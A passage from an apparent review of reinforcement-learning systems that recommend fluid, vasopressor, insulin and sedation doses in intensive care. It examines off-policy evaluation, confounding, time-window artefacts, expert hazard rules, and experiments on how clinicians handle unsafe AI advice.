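Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using 5,366 Boston patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. For much of the time when the patient described earlier had low blood pressure, the rebuilt system recommended no treatment. The original system's developers objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one patient might be an outlier. They were right that the example does not establish how the original system behaves, but it does show that a policy can look much better than doctors in off-policy evaluation and still leave a patient with dangerously low blood pressure untreated. The rebuilt system's estimated value was 40, which corresponds to roughly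 30% mortality in a group where 40% had died.

In discussing rare actions and rare events, the two sides were partly addressing different problems. The developers had excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training data. This keeps the system from recommending treatments that almost nobody had tried, although five cases still give only a very rough estimate of a treatment's effect. The critics were more worried about rare events, such as a patient who suddenly deteriorates. The model considers only the patient's current state, so it treats two patients with the same blood pressure as alike even if one has been getting worse for hours. The developers did not answer this point in their reply.

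Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that 750 states describe patients well enough. The developers simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Of the simulated patients, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of the real patients, and the average simulated record lasted 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42 for the real records. This check can catch gross errors, but a model built by counting transitions should reproduce the averages of its source data. It could still be wrong about a particular state, or about treatments that doctors rarely chose in that state.

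The objection to four-hour steps was stronger. Vasopressors work almost immediately, so a patient's pressure can collapse, and recover after treatment, within a single step. The summary of that step may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and an algorithm could learn that vasopressors help patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and described it as a compromise between the available data and the need to follow sudden changes. The problem matters a great deal here because the system departed from practice mainly by recommending low doses of vasopressor for more patients, including some who were not in shock.

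The developers had a better answer to the complaint that their reward counted only survival and ignored blood pressure. They noted that randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between higher and lower blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements sometimes worsen survival. The vasopressin system described earlier does reward short-term improvements, and it drew the opposite criticism.

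Finally, the critics compared the plots of mortality against the gap between given and recommended doses. In the Boston data, mortality was nearly twice as high when patients received 1.2 litres less fluid than the system advised. In the Philips data, mortality was not visibly different at the same shortfall. The developers attributed this partly to noise, since the Boston test group had only 3,417 patients. They also disclosed a flaw that the critics had not mentioned: the plots used each patient's average gap, so someone who received a litre more than advised and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. When the developers added up the absolute differences instead, the curves changed shape.

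Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for patients. The developers called it a proof of concept and accepted that this first version might have learned some incorrect decisions.

### A narrower question about vasopressin

Kalimouttou and colleagues avoided some of these problems in OVISS, their vasopressin study. Their system makes one yes-or-no decision each hour, and all the patients were in septic shock and already receiving norepinephrine. Every patient was therefore a plausible candidate for vasopressin, whereas nearly two-thirds of the patients in the AI Clinician study never received a vasopressor.

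The study included 14,453 patients from four datasets. The researchers trained the system on patients from five University of California, San Francisco hospitals and tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on the three outside datasets. In the outside datasets, the system recommended starting vasopressin more often, at lower norepinephrine doses and earlier in the illness than doctors did. The median organ-failure score was 7 and the median lactate 2.5 when the system recommended starting the drug, compared with 9 and 3.6 when doctors started it.

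Importance sampling estimated an overall advantage of 31 points for the system (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients from the training hospitals, the difference was only 15 points, with an interval too wide to be of much use (−48 to 129). The main result, the adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 for death in hospital (interval 0.73 to 0.91), came from a separate regression that compared hours in which the doctors' action matched the system's with hours in which it did not. Matching was also associated with about half the odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support, but with no difference in the odds of needing a ventilator.

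Of the 2,362 patients for whom both the system and the doctors chose vasopressin at some point, only 338 started it in the hour the system recommended. The regression can still use data from the other patients because it compares treatment hour by hour, but its result doesn't directly measure what happens to patients treated according to the rule from start to finish.

The researchers also ran two falsification tests, which repeat an analysis with a negative control (an exposure that should not affect the outcome, or an outcome that the exposure should not affect). If an association appears, the analysis is biased. In one test, they replaced the outcome of death with whether death occurred in an odd rather than an even hour, and found no clear association with following the system (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is reassuring about some technical errors, but the test could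 hardly have detected the most worrying bias. If the patients whose care matched the system were already less sick, they would die less often in odd and even hours alike, and the ratio of odd-hour to even-hour deaths would stay the same.

In the other test, the researchers replaced the system's rule with one that starts vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock begins. Following that rule was not clearly associated with mortality either (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This test is more useful because it is evidence against the idea that any early start would look beneficial in these records. However, it is an awkward negative control because there is no strong reason to expect a null result. If the system is right that most patients benefit from early vasopressin, giving it to everyone at two hours should help many of them.

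The main result was sensitive to choices in the analysis. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, so that a reward one day away counts for 29% of an immediate one, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval (0.79 to 1.11) included 1, meaning no effect. The association also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps and when they weighted every component of the reward equally. After they added information about the hospital and the intensive care unit, the odds ratio in the Pennsylvania dataset was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). None of the original choices was obviously correct, and a clinician has no particular reason to trust the version that reached significance over those that did not, although some of the changes produce a different rule, which might simply be worse.

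### Moving a policy to other hospitals

A policy is transportable if it works in places other than where it was learned. The OVISS datasets differ in ways that make transportability hard to judge. The table gives median norepinephrine doses in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| | California (training) | Boston, MIMIC-IV | 208 US hospitals, eICU | Pennsylvania, UPMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,608 | 3,056 | 910 | 6,251 |
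| Norepinephrine dose at onset of shock | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Doctors started vasopressin | 25% | 48% | 20% | 24% |
| Norepinephrine dose when doctors started it | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Norepinephrine dose when the system would start it | not reported | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Died in hospital | 44% | 38% | 28% | 43% |

Doctors at the training hospitals typically added vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14, which is lower than the system's median in any of the outside datasets. The system's early start, which looks unusual in Pennsylvania, may therefore partly reflect local custom in California. Local custom cannot explain why the system recommends vasopressin for so many patients, since the California doctors gave it to only a quarter of theirs.

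The system's timing relative to the 2026 sepsis guideline also varies by location. Its median of 0.35 in the eICU hospitals is slightly later than the guideline panel's typical 0.3, but its medians in Boston and Pennsylvania are earlier. In all three datasets, the proportion of patients treated is between 87% and 89%, which is hard to reconcile with the guideline.

Other differences probably come from the records rather than the patients. In the OVISS data, 57% of the Pennsylvania patients were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 1% of the Boston patients, and only 9% of the Boston patients were ventilated at any time. In the AI Clinician's data from the same Boston hospital, which included many patients who were less sick, 55% had been on a ventilator. The low OVISS figures seem more likely to reflect how the data were recorded or extracted than how doctors treated shock. Ventilation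 is one of the system's inputs, so this kind of error could make a patient appear healthier in the system's data than at the bedside.

A system tested at many hospitals is still untested on poor records if those hospitals all keep good ones. The AI Clinician's developers excluded 331 of the 459 intensive care units in the Philips database because their records of fluids and vasopressors were too sparse, so a hospital with similar gaps can't assume that the published results apply to it. OVISS included no hospitals in low- or middle-income countries, where treatment may differ more than it does between Boston and Pittsburgh.

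### How much the records reveal about treatment

Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, asked whether sepsis records show any effect of dosing that a system could learn from. They trained models on hourly data from 33,779 patients in MIMIC-IV and the eICU database to predict how three severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Only some of the models had as input the fluid and vasopressor doses that doctors gave during those hours.

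Knowing the doses barely improved the predictions. Even for models that had learned from real doses, shuffling the doses among patients or setting them all to zero changed the typical error by no more than 0.1 standard deviations. When Park and colleagues tried to predict the doses from the patient's condition, the predictions were poor, especially for fluids. Doctors gave similar patients different doses, so consistent treatment does not explain why the doses added so little to predictions of what happened next.

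One explanation is that a fairly wide range of doses works about equally well for a given patient. Another is that the models made poor use of the treatment data, and Park and colleagues call their results preliminary for reasons like this. A third is that the doses matter a great deal and doctors adjust them well. A doctor who raises the vasopressor dose whenever a patient worsens may keep the patient stable, and the records will then show similar outcomes after high and low doses. The result is therefore weak evidence that doses are unimportant. It is better evidence that good doses are hard to tell from slightly worse ones in these records, and it is another reason to doubt that the AI Clinician's very large estimated gain came from better dosing.

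If the records contain only a faint signal, the analysts' choices can determine which policy scores best. *Position* (2024), a critical reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of algorithms changed considerably with the evaluation measure and with how states and rewards were defined, and in some settings policies that chose treatments at random beat the learned ones. A single favourable comparison is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the alternatives they tried.

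Reasonable-looking doses do not show that a policy is better than imitating doctors. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compared three ways of learning a policy, one of which simply imitated doctors. All three policies recommended more vasopressor when blood pressure was low and less when it was high, as a doctor would expect. Estimates of their value from importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation varied substantially, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so the study could not establish that either of the other two policies was better than imitation.

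### Why patients who matched the system did better

The finding that patients did best when their care matched the system is probably the most persuasive one to clinicians, because it concerns real deaths and they can understand it without knowing reinforcement learning. It is also easy to misread. A study of sedatives and painkillers is an unusually clear example, because it produced two policies from the same patients, and this comparison supported one policy but counted against the other.

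*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) describes policies trained on 47,144 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV to set hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. One policy was trained only to reduce pain, and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with deaths weighted ten times as heavily. The researchers scored how closely each patient's actual doses matched each policy. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with higher mortality (a correlation of 0.119), while closer agreement with the joint policy was associated with lower mortality (−0.316).

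Romero-Hernández and Camara conclude that including survival in the reward could be critical for learning safer policies. That is plausible, and a reward that ignores death is hard to defend in any case. But they also traced the difference to how the two policies responded to patients with many other illnesses, which suggests that the correlations could have opposite signs even if neither policy would change any outcome. Such patients die more often whatever sedation they receive. If a policy departs from doctors' doses mainly in these patients, agreement will be lowest among the people most likely to die and the policy will look protective, whereas a policy that departs mainly in healthier patients will look harmful.

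An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a system's advice has no effect on survival. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are less sick, with a 10% risk of death, and 500 are sicker, with a 40% risk. The treatment doctors choose happens to match the system's advice for 80% of the less sick patients and 40% of the sicker ones.

| | Care matched | Deaths | Care differed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
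| Less sick | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Sicker | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| All patients | 600 | 120 (20%) | 400 | 130 (32.5%) |

Mortality is 20% when care matched the advice and 32.5% when it did not, even though the advice is useless. Doctors and a learned system probably agree more often about less sick patients, because many of these patients need little treatment and their records contain fewer unusual events. The AI Clinician's plots of dose gaps and the sedation study's correlations do not adjust for how sick patients were, so differences in severity could explain both.

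OVISS did adjust for severity, which in the example would mean comparing patients within each row, where the difference disappears. But differences between patients that the records leave out could still bias the result. Suppose that, among patients who look identical on record, half have a 30% risk of death and half have a 50% risk, for an average close to the actual mortality in the outside datasets. Suppose also that doctors' decisions match the system's recommendations for 65% of the lower-risk half and 40% of the higher-risk half. These differences are not extreme, but they would produce an odds ratio for death of 0.81, exactly the OVISS result, even if vasopressin did nothing.

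Kalimouttou and colleagues mention, as one way the rule might improve outcomes, that early vasopressin may reflect greater vigilance and closer monitoring. That vigilance could be the hidden factor. A team that quickly notices a patient deteriorating may start vasopressin early and also find and drain an abscess early. In that case the patient benefits from the team's attention, and a less attentive team that started vasopressin because a recommendation appeared on a screen would not get the same result.

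Decisions to stop active treatment can create the same pattern. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often stop vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, and that hospital records frequently have no label to distinguish this from recovery. Studies of patients who died in intensive care have found that between 0% and 84% had life-sustaining treatment withdrawn. A system trained to maximise survival will usually recommend continuing treatment in such cases. The doctors' care then differs from the system's advice shortly before the patient dies, which makes it look as if ignoring the advice led to the death.

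The AI Clinician's developers tried to remove comfort care cases by excluding patients who had received vasopressors, were no longer receiving them when the data ended, and died within the next 24 hours. This removes many such cases, but because it depends on the patient having died, it also removes patients who died because a doctor stopped the drug too soon. Patients who survived the same decision stay in the data, so stopping vasopressors looks safer than it was. A more reliable exclusion would use the decision to limit treatment, at the time doctors made it, where the hospital recorded one.

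*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of such systems, advises treating most of their outputs as hypotheses rather than prescriptions. Early vasopressin is a reasonable hypothesis because the drug is already in common use and the suggested doses overlap with current practice. To find out whether the system's advice saves lives, however, researchers would have to compare similar patients who did and did not receive it, in a setting where neither the patient's condition nor the quality of the team determined who did.

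## Simulations and safety tests of dosing systems

Hospital records give the outcome of only the treatment each patient received, so researchers can't look up what would have happened with a different dose. A simulator, which is a set of equations for how the body responds to a drug, lets them run the same virtual patient twice from the same starting point with different doses. Any difference in outcome is then due to the dose, so they can tell when a recommendation is wrong. Researchers can also generate artificial records from the simulator, train a system on them, and let it treat virtual patients to see whether it does as well as estimated from the records.

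*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that applied reinforcement learning to health records. Forty-five evaluated their systems only on past data, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial in patients. The choice of test depends partly on the disease. Diabetes has a well-established simulator, but sepsis has nothing comparable, so researchers have checked sepsis systems against safety rules written by experts.

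### Matching a dose with the wrong moment

Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning methods are designed for decisions at regular intervals. Developers therefore divide each patient's stay into equal windows, such as the AI Clinician's four-hour windows, and summarise the data in each. Frost and colleagues found this practice, called temporal resampling, in 43 of the 50 studies.

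Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low all morning. A doctor starts norepinephrine just after noon, and the pressure rises. With invented numbers, the summary might look like this:

| Window | Average blood pressure | Norepinephrine dose |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 to 12:00 | 52 | 0 |
| 12:00 to 16:00 | 70 | 0.20 |

The doctor gave the dose because the pressure was 52, and the dose raised it to 70. But a system that reads each row as a patient's state followed by the doctor's response will learn that doctors give norepinephrine at a pressure of 70 and nothing at 52. This error is called time misalignment, and critics of the AI Clinician's four-hour steps had warned of it. An evaluation that uses the same table will repeat the error.

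Sun and Tang avoid this by pairing the state in one row with the treatment in the next, which correctly matches 52 with 0.20. But this pairing can create the opposite problem. Suppose the pressure was normal all morning and fell at 12:30, and the doctor responded by starting norepinephrine at 12:44. The drop and the dose are both in the second row, so the new pairing matches the dose with the morning's normal pressure, and the drop seems to follow the drug.

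Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions to see how often this happens. Staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading 39,342 times, and lowered or stopped it after a low one 2,049 times. Even with one-hour windows, the reading and the response fell in the same window in more than 70% of these cases. That is about what one would expect, since the median response to a high reading took 14 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart share a randomly placed one-hour window about 77% of the time (46/60), and a four-hour window about 94% of the time.

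Averaging also hides dangerous readings. Glucose readings of 3 mmol/L and then 13 mmol/L average 8, which is normal, although the first was too low and the second too high.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues used a third approach in their sepsis experiments. They ended a time window at the moment of treatment and moved later measurements into the next window. This keeps cause and effect in order, but they note that it is rare in reinforcement learning research.

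### A simulated trial in diabetes

Frost and colleagues then tested how much resampling matters for treatment. They used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of automated insulin delivery. They simulated 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children, who differed in traits such as insulin sensitivity and how fast the stomach empties. Each simulated stay lasted 48 hours, or ended early if glucose reached an extreme level (below 0.6 or above 33.3 mmol/L).

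A computer program trained on the simulator acted as the clinician. The researchers chose a competent but imperfect version so that a learned policy would have room to improve on it. The program adjusted the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers made four sets of records from its decisions: one with the original timings, one that treated every ten minutes as a separate decision, and two that summarised the data in two-hour and four-hour windows.

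For the records with original timings, they used a form of reinforcement learning that allows for gaps of different lengths. It estimates the value of a decision as

r + γ^Δt V(s′),

where Δt is the number of ten-minute steps until the next decision, r is the reward collected in the meantime, and V(s′) is again the value of the next state. With γ at 0.99, V(s′) counts for 99% if the next decision is ten minutes away and for about 89% if it is two hours away.

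The team trained three algorithms 50 times on each set of records and tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients held out of training. One algorithm imitated the simulated clinician. The other two, conservative Q-learning and the related implicit Q-learning, were meant to improve on it.

Both of these did substantially better than the clinician after learning from the original timings. After learning from four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician and scored up to 60% lower than with the original timings. Results from two-hour windows fell in between, but were still no better than the clinician's. When policies imitated a competent clinician from windowed records, nearly every simulated stay ended early at an extreme glucose level.

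Part of the reason is that the simulated clinician changed the dose at least every two hours, so each four-hour window merged two or more decisions into an average dose that nobody had chosen. The ten-minute records contain no such averages, but only one algorithm trained on them outperformed the clinician, and only modestly. Frost and colleagues suggest that these policies learned to dose as if each dose could be corrected ten minutes later, when in practice the next correction might be two hours away.

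Fitted Q evaluation, a standard method, did not reveal the loss. For policies trained on windowed records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate for policies trained on the other two sets of records. The evaluation learns the effect of each dose from records with the same distortions as the policy's training data, so it repeats the policy's errors about what insulin does. More records of the same kind would not correct these errors. In an earlier preprint, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), the team notes that it did not test importance sampling, the other common method.

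The loss might not be the same size in hospitals. The simulated clinician acted at random times, while real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates, and the simulator reports only a few measurements. Frost and colleagues say that both features may have made the policies unusually sensitive to resampling. The four-hour policies were also never tested at four-hour intervals, because the simulation required a decision every ten minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours. This mismatch could account for some of the loss, which might be smaller on a ward that adjusted doses every four hours. The result is still good evidence that a harmful policy can receive a favourable retrospective evaluation, since the researchers could compare the prediction with what happened in the simulation.

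### Do shorter windows help?

An obvious remedy is to shorten the windows. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours, using the same learning methods on the same 18,377 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis. They also tested each policy on records in all four window lengths, repeating or combining its doses where the lengths differed. With survival scored as 100 and death as 0, the doctors' treatment had a value of 94.1.

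These are the results for their more stable group of policies when tested on one-hour records:

| Window used in training | Estimated value (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1 to 98.0) | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0 to 99.4) | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6 to 96.4) | 50 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies trained on one-hour and two-hour windows performed best and most consistently overall. The evidence is modest because the intervals around the estimates overlap, and the estimates rest on the equivalent of 50 patients or fewer from a test group of about 2,750. The policies all scored about the same on records in four-hour format.

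Shorter windows also make evaluation harder, because more decisions per stay leave fewer matching patients. With eight-hour records, the effective sample size was above 300 for the same group of policies. Developers who want a finer description of the patient therefore have to accept that they mostly cannot evaluate it. Some still choose very long windows. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* describes a system that makes one decision every 24 hours, and acknowledges that this may miss rapid deterioration.

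### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

No sepsis simulator is good enough to find the limits of safe dosing, and experts disagree about the best treatment. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, therefore looked for decisions that most doctors would call dangerous. The team included developers of the AI Clinician and safety engineers from the University of York. They defined four hazards, which cover underdosing and overdosing of the two treatments the AI Clinician recommends, fluids and vasopressors.

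The table shows how often each risky situation arose in the training data and how often the doctors then made the hazardous choice. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | Situations | Doctors chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
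| Blood pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure 55 or lower, central venous pressure 5 or lower | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Blood pressure 75 or higher, central venous pressure 15 or higher, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 37% |

Overall, the doctors made a hazardous choice at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points (2.2%), and the AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079 (2.0%). The AI Clinician did better on three of the hazards, and the difference on the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant. The significance test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patient, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

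Doctors are unlikely to have been wrong more than half the time when they left very low pressure untreated. They did so more often in patients with low lactate and little organ failure, and Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the untreated patients were probably dying and receiving comfort care, despite the team's attempt to exclude such patients. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage. A system that ignored such reasons would score better on this test than a doctor who took them into account. The study did not examine whether patients fared worse after the choices it labelled hazardous.

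The team then retrained the system, subtracting 30 from its reward whenever a decision in the records met one of the four definitions. The new version would still have made a hazardous choice at 18,929 decision points (1.9%), which is 12% fewer than the doctors but only about 6% fewer than the original system. One possible reason for the remaining hazards is that the AI Clinician gives the same recommendation to everyone in a group of similar patients, only some of whom may have a pressure below 55. Developers who want to rule out a hazard altogether can block the recommendation before it reaches the clinician, whether or not the system has learned to avoid it.

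Festor and colleagues conclude that the constraints made the system safer without substantially reducing its performance. The estimated value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and about 0 for the doctors. On the original study's scale, 99.5 means that almost nobody dies and 0 means that half the doctors' patients die. In fact, 22.5% of the Boston patients died. The estimates are therefore too implausible to show whether the constraints increased deaths. The drop from 99.5 to 90 does not show this either, because the new penalties would lower the score even if survival stayed the same.

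### Abrupt changes in dose

Each of the four hazards concerns a single decision, so a sequence of doses can be dangerous without involving any of them. The body clears norepinephrine within minutes, so a sudden reduction in the dose can make blood pressure collapse. A sudden increase can raise blood pressure too much or disturb the heart's rhythm. Nurses and doctors usually change the dose gradually, but Habli and colleagues warned that a system that considers only the patient's present state may not.

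*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) reports how often its own sepsis policy recommended the largest possible change in vasopressor dose, between none and the highest dose range (a median of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute). The policy recommended this change, upwards or downwards, at least once for 35% of 2,160 test patients, whereas doctors had made it in 2.6%.

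The researchers retrained the policy, adding the latest change in dose to the description of the patient and penalising recommendations that differed from the previous dose by more than 0.75. The share of patients with a maximum jump fell to 7.9%, which is still three times the doctors' rate. The penalty does not apply to a change from the lowest non-zero range (median 0.04) to the highest, because that jump is 0.746, just under the threshold, although it is almost as abrupt as the jumps that are penalised.

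On the study's scale, the estimated value was 7.16 for the doctors, 10.9 for the first policy and 8.07 for the modified one. The modification therefore removed about three-quarters of the apparent advantage over doctors. Much of that advantage probably came from treatments that the records could not evaluate properly. Abrupt changes may really help patients, but this seems unlikely given how harmful doctors consider them.

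A simulator would remove another limitation of these counts. Jia and colleagues compared the policy's recommendations at successive points in each patient's recorded stay, but the patient was receiving the doctors' doses throughout. If the policy had been in control, its first dose would have changed the patient's condition, and its next recommendation might have been more gradual or more extreme.

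### Small design choices, different advice

Developers make many choices that have no obviously correct answer. Lu and colleagues tested how much five of them matter for a sepsis system, using the records of 7,956 patients. They began with a standard version and changed one feature at a time:

- whether the patient's state included past treatment
- whether windows lasted one hour or four
- whether the reward was short-term (a change in predicted 30-day mortality) or long-term (survival time and the patient's condition at the end of the stay)
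- which of two common types of neural network summarised the patient's history
- the random numbers that set the network's starting values

The recommendations were sensitive to all five. Some of this sensitivity makes medical sense. Vasopressors can have lasting effects on the heart and blood vessels that the next few measurements do not show, so a system should account for how much a patient has already received. The choice of reward also reflects disagreement about the goal of treatment. But there is no medical reason for a dose to depend on the random starting values, and Lu and colleagues had no reason to prefer one type of network over the other.

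The study compared versions by how often they recommended each combination of doses across all patients. This can understate the disagreement, because two versions may recommend high doses equally often but for different patients. A clinician questioning a surprising dose would learn more from what several retrained versions recommend for that patient. If they disagree widely, the dose probably depends more on the training process than on the patient. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the versions learned from the same records and could share a bias.

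### Dangers missing from the list

Expert rules work best for dangers that doctors already understand. No trial is needed to show that a patient whose blood pressure is already high should not get a maximum dose of vasopressor, and a system that recommends one is faulty whatever its estimated value. Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient. When a recommendation lacks support in the literature, the rules can accept it though it is harmful or reject it though it would help.

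A safety rule can penalize a correct discovery. Suppose that some patients with very low pressure but healthy organs do better without a vasopressor. A system might find this in the records, but the 30-point penalty would train it to give them one. The hazard rate would fall and the testers would record an improvement in safety, although these patients would do worse.

A harmful recommendation can also pass a safety test because nobody anticipated the harm. When the vasopressin system recommends starting the drug early, the patients are in shock and on modest doses of norepinephrine, so these recommendations would rarely trigger any of the four hazards. If early vasopressin damaged the bowel in some patients by reducing its blood supply, the count of hazardous decisions would not change.

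Simulators are similarly limited to the effects their equations describe. The diabetes simulator can expose a policy that lowers glucose too far because its equations describe how insulin affects glucose. But a simulated trial would miss a drug's undiscovered benefit or toxicity, however many virtual patients it included. This matters less for insulin, whose main effects are well understood, than for a new use of an old drug, where researchers may not have measured the relevant effect well enough to write an equation for it.

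## Experiments on how clinicians respond to unusual doses

Developers usually intend a dosing system to advise a clinician, who can reject a dangerous dose that earlier tests missed. Clinicians must recognise bad recommendations for this safeguard to work, and must also accept good ones for the system to be useful. Researchers have studied both by showing clinicians a patient's details together with a system's advice. Most of these experiments concern sepsis. No real patient received the doses, so the experiments can show how advice changes decisions but not how it affects survival.

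### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic of these experiments, in which 38 intensive care doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis. The room contained a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. The doctors examined each patient, chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a second opinion from a senior colleague. They could change their answers after seeing the AI's recommendation. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

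The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, and showed each doctor four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme underdoses or overdoses of fluid, vasopressor or both, much like those in the hazard tests of the AI Clinician. One was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively, which is true of most real dosing systems.

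The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts doctors who let the recommendation through but asked for a second opinion. A senior colleague probably would have rejected such extreme doses, but the experiment did not test this. Before they saw any advice, the doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases, so some of those requests were probably not a reaction to the recommendation. Unsafe advice raised the share of cases in which they wanted one to 57%, compared with 36% after safe advice.

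Doctors with less than five years of intensive care experience asked for help more often than more experienced doctors (70% versus 28%). They were not clearly worse at stopping unsafe advice, but asking for help is a safeguard only when a senior colleague is available.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had stopped the unsafe recommendation but then let it through. Two people are too few to reliably estimate how often this would happen. A colleague who has worked with the system for months might also be more persuasive than a researcher following a script.

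A third of the recommendations in this experiment were unsafe, whereas the AI Clinician's advice met one of the hazard definitions at only 2% of decision points. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped the same proportions as in the experiment, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones, so 94% of the advice they rejected would be safe. They might also stop fewer than 83% of the unsafe recommendations, because people who rarely see a bad recommendation may stop looking for one.

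Researchers cannot easily make AI errors as rare in an experiment as they are in practice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a study in which 35 clinicians made urgent decisions about blood transfusion and neurosurgery. Each clinician received nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. The researchers wanted enough errors to measure over-reliance (following advice when the clinician's own judgement would have been better) but not so many that participants would distrust the system. Distrust can also lead to mistakes. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* discusses algorithmic aversion, in which people who have seen a system make a mistake stop trusting it even though it performs better than they do.

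### Rejecting a dose but moving towards it

The doctors in the simulated unit changed their own prescriptions in 105 of 228 cases (46%). They stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, but their vasopressor doses still shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. A shift of 0.08 is large for this group. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed 19 of the same doctors and found that their initial doses were typically only 0.04 from the group's average.

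Festor and colleagues measured the influence of advice as

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose).

An influence of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a doctor who would give 0.10 sees a recommendation of 0.15 and moves to 0.11. The influence is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. If the recommendation is 0.50 and the doctor moves to 0.18, the influence is 0.08/0.40, also 0.2, but the dose has changed eight times as much.

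In the experiment, safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly in how much they influenced doctors. An extreme recommendation can therefore move a dose a long way even if the doctor gives it no more weight than a sensible one. Few of the 19 doctors came close to adopting the unsafe doses, though. On average, final vasopressor doses were still 0.30 away from the unsafe recommendation. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, so a colleague might have noticed the change.

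### Advice with and without an explanation

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors read descriptions of patients on a computer and chose fluid and vasopressor doses. They saw each description with no advice, with the range of doses that doctors had given similar patients, with the AI's doses, or with the AI's doses and an explanation. The AI's doses were real recommendations from the AI Clinician. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare prescriptions for that patient with and without advice.

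| Information shown | Difference in fluid (mL per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for information about other doctors' doses. The figures probably overstate the effect of the advice, because they count differences in either direction, and two groups of doctors would differ somewhat by chance. It is also hard to say whether doctors trust an AI more than they trust their peers, because the AI gave a single dose while the peer information showed a spread of doses.

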